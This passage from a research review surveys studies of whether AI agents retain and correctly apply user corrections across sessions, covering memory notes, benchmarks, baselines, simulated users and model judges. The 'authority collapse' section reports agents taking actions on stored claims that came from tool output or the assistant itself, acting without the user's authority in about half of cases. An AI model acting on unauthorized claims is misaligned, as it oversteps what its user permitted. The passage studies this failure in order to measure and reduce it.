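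Newer models failed much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest model in each of four families, the rate was still 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim, compared with 16.8% when it hadn't.

Mao and colleagues then tested ways to undo a claim with one model, MiniMax-M3. Each correction took two messages, and the table shows failure rates on later questions about the same subject:

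| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent receives an instruction to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Editing the note works better because only the note carries over to the next session. If a user writes "actually, I was wrong about that" but the agent doesn't update the note, the old claim returns then. The differences look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so most runs had no note to correct.

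Even directly asking the agent to edit its notes did not reliably remove a claim. After two such requests, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still somewhere in the notes. The failure rate still fell, perhaps because some notes recorded that the user had withdrawn the claim. Anyone who needs a mistaken rule removed is safer opening the file to check that it is gone.

A strong instruction not to save such claims also helped. With Hermes-Agent, it reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2% and the overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. If each avoided note prevented failure at the average rate, having fewer notes would explain only about 3 points (8.6 × 0.325) of the 6-point drop in failures. The instruction probably also improved the remaining notes, which overstated the user's claim less often.

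### Authority collapse

Treating every note as unverified produced the lowest failure rates, but it could also make an agent treat a valid correction as unreliable. Agents need information about which notes they may act on, and memory systems often discard it.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss authority collapse, in which a system stores a claim but drops the source details that limited how the agent could use it. For example, "the user lives in Seattle" could come from the user or from someone else's message. Only the user's own statement should let the agent change the address on their account, but the stored sentence is the same in both cases. Similarly, "send logs to the shared server" could be the user's instruction or an agent's suggestion that the user ignored.

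The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim, and in the other, the same claim came from a source that couldn't authorize the later action, such as a tool's output or the assistant itself. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing systems, with each of seven models. Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception avoided it by saving none of the unauthorized claims.

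On average, systems saved 26.0% of the unauthorized claims. They dropped the limits on use from 17.8% of all unauthorized claims, or about two-thirds of those they saved.

Zhan and colleagues next gave agents a stored claim and a task that depended on it:

| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted correctly with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
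| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

Agents given only the claim couldn't tell the two cases apart. The general warning made them act less often in both cases, reducing legitimate actions as much as forbidden ones. Only the explicit label stopped most forbidden actions without reducing legitimate ones.

Labels also worked when a model assigned them automatically. In a test of the whole process, from writing the memory to acting on it, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on authorized tasks stayed at about 40%. But the labels show only who made a claim. The developer's mistaken statement about the payment provider and the instruction "Don't add tests" would both get the highest label because they came from the user.

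An agent also has to know where an authorized rule applies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with arrangements that an assistant had proposed, such as declining sales pitches without asking. In some conversations, the user accepted the proposal only for certain situations. The agent was tested on pairs of situations, and had to act in the one the user had approved and ask first in the one the user hadn't. With the full conversation in context, four smaller models handled both situations correctly in only 5% to 43% of pairs.

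Stating whether the user had accepted each proposal helped some models. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 17% with the proposals alone and 37% when their status was included. When the researchers also told it how to act on each status, it got better at distinguishing accepted proposals from ignored ones, but its score on scope fell to 33%.

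## How correction persistence is measured

The paired situations that Chen and colleagues used catch both an agent that applies every correction everywhere and one that never applies any.

### What a sound test includes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent keeps the correction "Use the project's logger, not print." A sound test has six parts:

| Part of the test | In the logger example | Error it prevents |
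|---|---|---|
| The user gives the correction once | The developer types it at step 40 and never repeats it | Crediting memory for the effect of repetition |
| Something comes between | 200 more steps, a compaction or a new session | Measuring obedience to the latest message |
| A new situation where it applies | The agent adds error handling to the refunds service | Mistaking a copy of the corrected line for learning |
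| A situation where it doesn't apply | The agent writes a script that prints results for another program | Rewarding an agent that applies it everywhere |
| No reminder | The request doesn't mention logging, and nobody objects during the test | Measuring obedience to a fresh instruction |
| A baseline | The same agent does the same tasks without ever getting the correction | Crediting the correction for what the agent does anyway |

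Information can also leak between test scenarios or from training data into test data. Vahdat and Vaezipoor start every DC-Bench scenario with an empty memory, so a correction from one scenario can't help in another. Zhou and colleagues split their data by whole tasks, so the early part of a task is never used as training data for a test on the later part.

In the coding experiment, the simulated user kept giving feedback during the test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from stored lessons was more than three times as large after these reminders as before them. The gain before the reminders is the cleaner measure of what the agent carried over from previous tasks.

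### Five quantities

Studies of memory report at least five different things, often under the same name. Two are retention and compliance. The other three are recall, transfer and restraint:

- Recall is whether the agent gives the right answer when someone asks how the project logs errors.
- Transfer is whether the agent also uses the logger in a case unlike the one that prompted the correction, such as a different service.
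- Restraint is whether the agent still prints in the script that is supposed to print.

Any of the five measures can be high while another is low. In Zhu and Yuan's study, models could usually restate the rules they broke. In the coding histories that Wang and colleagues took from GitHub issues, the model usually chose the compliant response even after compaction had removed nearly every constraint.

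A memory system can make an agent follow corrections more often overall but also lead it to apply them where it shouldn't. In seven of DC-Bench's 71 scenarios, the agent scored 100% without memory. The labels on these scenarios, such as "no_persist" and "neg_transfer", suggest that the right response was to leave a correction unapplied. Vahdat and Vaezipoor report that each of the first four versions of their memory system failed at least one of the seven, even as average compliance rose.

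### What the main benchmarks score

*LongMemEval* (2024) tests recall in chat assistants. According to *ENGRAM* (2025), it has 500 questions, and the commonly used version pairs each with a history of about 115,000 tokens. *DeferMem* (2026) describes a larger version with about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens per question. Some questions require recalling one fact, and others require combining information from several sessions or working out when something happened. Others test whether the assistant uses the latest version of a changed fact, or declines to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

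The benchmark's questions about changed facts are the closest to corrections. An assistant that passes them could probably say where the payments logger is now, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would use that logger when writing code. *Beyond Recall* (2026), which proposes a different way to represent users, notes that every correct answer is a fact that someone stated in the conversation. It reports that published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%.

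*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks in which an agent has to act on what it learned in earlier sessions. Tasks have about seven parts on average, each in its own session. In the shopping tasks, an agent that has bought a television may later have to choose a stand that fits it. In the travel tasks, one person's itinerary is fixed and five to eight others join one at a time, with requests such as a hotel rated at least two levels above another traveler's. The remaining tasks are either web searches with a growing list of conditions or proofs from research papers.

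Nobody corrects the agent in these tasks, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to memory, since some of the proofs would be hard even with every earlier result in view. The travel tasks were too hard to show which memory works better, because every agent's success rate rounded to zero. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran them with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave credit for each satisfied constraint, but every memory design still scored between 2.6% and 4.0%.

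The same travel tasks can also be easy. In Zhou and colleagues' version, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93.3% of the questions correctly with no memory of earlier tasks. It is a newer model, and they kept each task's questions in one continuous session, so the agent could see the earlier itineraries without storing anything. Only the user preferences they had added tested the agent's memory.

They did the same with *ClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that build up beliefs over several sessions and have to revise them as information changes. The original paper lists 337 rounds in 12 scenarios, with rule-based checks of the results. Zhou and colleagues' violation rates for ClawArena measure obedience to their simulated users, which the original benchmark doesn't test.

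Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt coding tasks from real sessions. They started with 11,260 recordings and kept 109, because they needed code they could restore, a clear goal and a result they could check. After each of the agent's turns, a simulated user either stays silent or sends a message based on what the real user had wanted. One model scores the final code against a fixed list of goals, and another labels the simulated user's messages to calculate:

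User Correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge only hints that something may be wrong. Across seven models, those with higher User Correction scores tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.92). Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs with a score of 1.38 per task, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% with a score of 2.17.

This score measures how much correcting an agent needs, but not how long a correction lasts, because it doesn't distinguish correcting two different mistakes from correcting the same mistake twice. The goals also fit some corrections badly. Even the recorded solutions missed some goals, and about 35% of the missed goals concerned the working process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing, which can't be checked from a finished patch.

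The table shows what these benchmarks and four described earlier measure. "Indirectly" means that ignoring earlier information can make the agent fail, but the score doesn't isolate that cause.

| Benchmark | Retention | Recall | Compliance | Transfer | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| MemoryArena | – | – | Indirectly | – | – |
| ClawArena | – | Partly | Indirectly | – | – |
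| SWE-Together | – | – | Indirectly | – | – |
| EVOCODE-BENCH | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| CONPACT | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| TellOnce diagnostic | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| DC-Bench | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only CONPACT measures retention directly, so a low DC-Bench score could mean either that the memory system lost the correction or that the agent ignored it. An agent could also score high on CONPACT while applying its constraints too widely, because only DC-Bench measures restraint.

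### Subtracting what the agent would have done anyway

A raw compliance rate includes the times the agent would have done the right thing without the correction. One way to remove them is to calculate how much of the possible improvement the memory achieved:

share of possible gain = (compliance with memory − compliance without) / (1 − compliance without)

In Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic, agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no rules and 42.5% with Mem0. The gain with Mem0 was therefore (0.425 − 0.316) / (1 − 0.316), or about 16%, of the possible improvement over the no-rules score.

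| What the agent received | Checks satisfied | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.5% | 16% |
| All rules as text | 55.0% | 34% |
| Compiled rules with checks | 70.1% | 56% |

Mem0 achieved less than a third of the compiled rules' improvement, even though its raw figure was more than half as good as theirs. CONPACT's formula differs only in its ceiling, the agent's compliance right after a reminder instead of 100%.

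No baseline is possible for the GitHub histories, because the agents had the constraints from the start and deleting the sentence that stated a constraint wouldn't remove its influence on everything they did afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore don't calculate a corrected score for those histories, and the high compliance in them doesn't show how much the constraints mattered.

A baseline should also differ from the test in only one way. CONPACT compares a compacted history that had contained the constraint with a full history that never did, so the two histories differ in length as well. LLMLingua-2 retained none of the constraints in the tool-use histories, but compliance was still 50.1%, compared with 46.1% at baseline.

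The problem is larger when Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses the response. It complied 44.5% of the time without the constraint and 59.8% after compaction, a gain of about 15 points. But the summaries retained only 18.5% of the constraints. If Qwen had followed every retained constraint and otherwise behaved as it did at baseline, the gain would have been about 10 points (0.185 × 55.5). The rest probably came from the shorter history, so a compacted history without the constraint would be a fairer baseline.

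The formula doesn't work for restraint. An agent that has never received a correction can't over-apply it, so its baseline is often 100%, which makes the denominator zero. Reporting the drop is simpler. For example, restraint fell 60 points in one DC-Bench scenario with the first version of the memory system.

### What 29 checks can show

Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic has 29 checks. If a single model satisfies 55% of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

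1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 29) ≈ 0.18

The model's true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%. With the baseline held at 31.6%, the model could have achieved anywhere from 8% to 61% of the possible gain over that baseline.

Even this range assumes that the checks are independent, but they come from only 19 tasks and one developer's preferences. Averaging six models smooths out differences between them but doesn't make up for the small number of checks, because every model faced the same 29. Zhou and colleagues say that the absolute rates reflect this one person's preferences. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, since each condition used the same checks. A researcher would need about 380 independent checks to measure one model's compliance to within five percentage points.

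### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers simulate users because a recorded message may make no sense when replayed to a new agent. For example, a developer's complaint that an agent committed code too early doesn't apply if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

Wu and colleagues tested their simulator by showing annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user. The annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A simulated user that sounds human may still fail to object at the right time.

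*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 real sessions with agents instructed either to repeat or to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to. In 96.1% of the replays that used SWE-Together's simulator, the simulator let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. The simulator works from a script of the user's recorded messages, and often none of them fitted what the new agent had done. It may therefore undercount corrections for agents that repeat a mistake in a new form.

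Kim and colleagues' own simulator works from a list of the outcomes the user wanted. Each has criteria for accepting the work and, where needed, conditions for raising the request. It can object to an early commit whenever one happens. They scored each replay as:

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

The message counts leave out the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals but needs five messages where the real user sent three scores 0.8 × (3 + 1)/(5 + 1), or about 0.53. Any extra message lowers the score, whether or not it repeats a correction.

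The agents that avoided the unwanted actions should score higher. They won 66.3% of comparisons with the new simulator, a statistically significant result, and 55.6% with SWE-Together's, which was not significant. A simulator that couldn't distinguish between the agents would give 50%. The new simulator let the agent continue wrongly in just 5.6% of replays, but in 52.2% it asked for work that the real user had never requested.

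In a separate study, 16 people reviewed replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go. A simulated user that never gives up will repeat corrections more often than a real person would.

Zhou and colleagues found that their simulator predicts when a person will correct an agent much better than it predicts what the correction will be. They compared it with five AI researchers at 790 points in real conversations. The simulator objected at 95.3% of the points where the researcher had objected and stayed silent at 94.0% of the others. When the researcher had objected, the simulator's feedback expressed the same preference 66.8% of the time.

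### Model judges and multiple-choice questions

Language models are good at judging whether a summary contains a rule. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed on 98.5% of 1,985 cases. GPT-5.4 also matched a human annotator on all 50 cases they both judged, but with a sample that small, its true error rate could be as high as 6%.

Behaviour is harder to judge because the evidence is often incomplete. When the model in CONPACT wrote its own responses, the judge sometimes had too little information to decide, and the main results leave those cases out. The baseline could be anywhere from 20.7% to 46.3%, depending on whether those cases count as violations or as compliance. That range is much wider than the reported four-point difference between the baseline and compliance after compaction. Zhou and colleagues count unclear answers as non-violations, so their violation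 rates could be too low. Checking with a program avoids this problem when the behaviour is easy to detect, such as writing the comment required of McMillan's agents.

Multiple-choice questions make scoring easier but can distort the result. Wang and colleagues tested six constraints both ways:

| Condition | Chose the compliant answer | Acted compliantly |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 43.3% | 27.8% |
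| Constraint in the full history | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Constraint in the history before compaction | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Constraint restated after the summary | 97.0% | 99.7% |

By CONPACT's formula, compaction reduced the constraint's effect from 0.42 to 0.11 in the multiple-choice version, a smaller loss than the drop from 0.63 to 0.06 when the model acted. Multiple-choice questions also show the model the compliant option, such as drafting an email to Sarah for approval, which an agent carrying out the task would have to think of itself.

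In Li, Yao and Zheng's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better at naming the right action than at taking it.

### Newer models and longer periods

Many of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. MemoryArena's main results use GPT-5-mini, and the best model in the SWE-Together paper is Claude Opus 4.8. Old results can quickly become misleading, since GPT-6 Sol failed far less often than GPT-5.5 in Mao and colleagues' study of users' doubtful claims. But newer models don't improve in every respect. In Xu and Wu's experiment, GPT-6 Sol almost always followed outdated instruction files.

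Kim and colleagues tested newer models on 58 replayed tasks. The scores use the formula above, so an agent that needs fewer messages than the real user sent gets a bonus:

| Model | Average score | Rank when requests didn't depend on events | Rank when some did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 3 | 3 |
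| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 5 | 5 |

The last column covers 23 tasks in which an event during the work, such as a failing test, could prompt the user to make a new request. Such requests are closer to corrections than those in the other 35 tasks, which didn't depend on such events. GPT-6 Sol fell from first to fourth, so a single ranking can hide how well an agent responds to a user who reacts to its work. But the groups are small, and each model attempted each task only once.

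Kim and colleagues also compared their ranking of five models with Agent Arena's, which comes from real users' sessions. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement with Agent Arena was 0.80 for their ranking and 0.60 for SWE-Together's. That difference amounts to the order of one pair of models, so it is weak evidence that the new simulator is more realistic.

Stronger models have come out since, and there don't appear to be published tests of whether they keep a user's corrections from one session to the next.

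Evidence from real users over long periods is even scarcer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi followed one repository for six weeks, and the team that built its rule file from code reviews reported on about four weeks. Zhou and colleagues used transcripts of one developer's work over two months to build a test, but didn't follow what happened to each correction. MemPABench covers four months, but its users are simulated.

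No study appears to have followed a large group of real users for weeks while recording each standing correction and every later situation where it applied. Such a study would have to include the times the agent complied and the user said nothing. It could get a baseline by hiding each stored correction from the agent in a random share of the sessions where it applies, although users would then face some mistakes they had already corrected.
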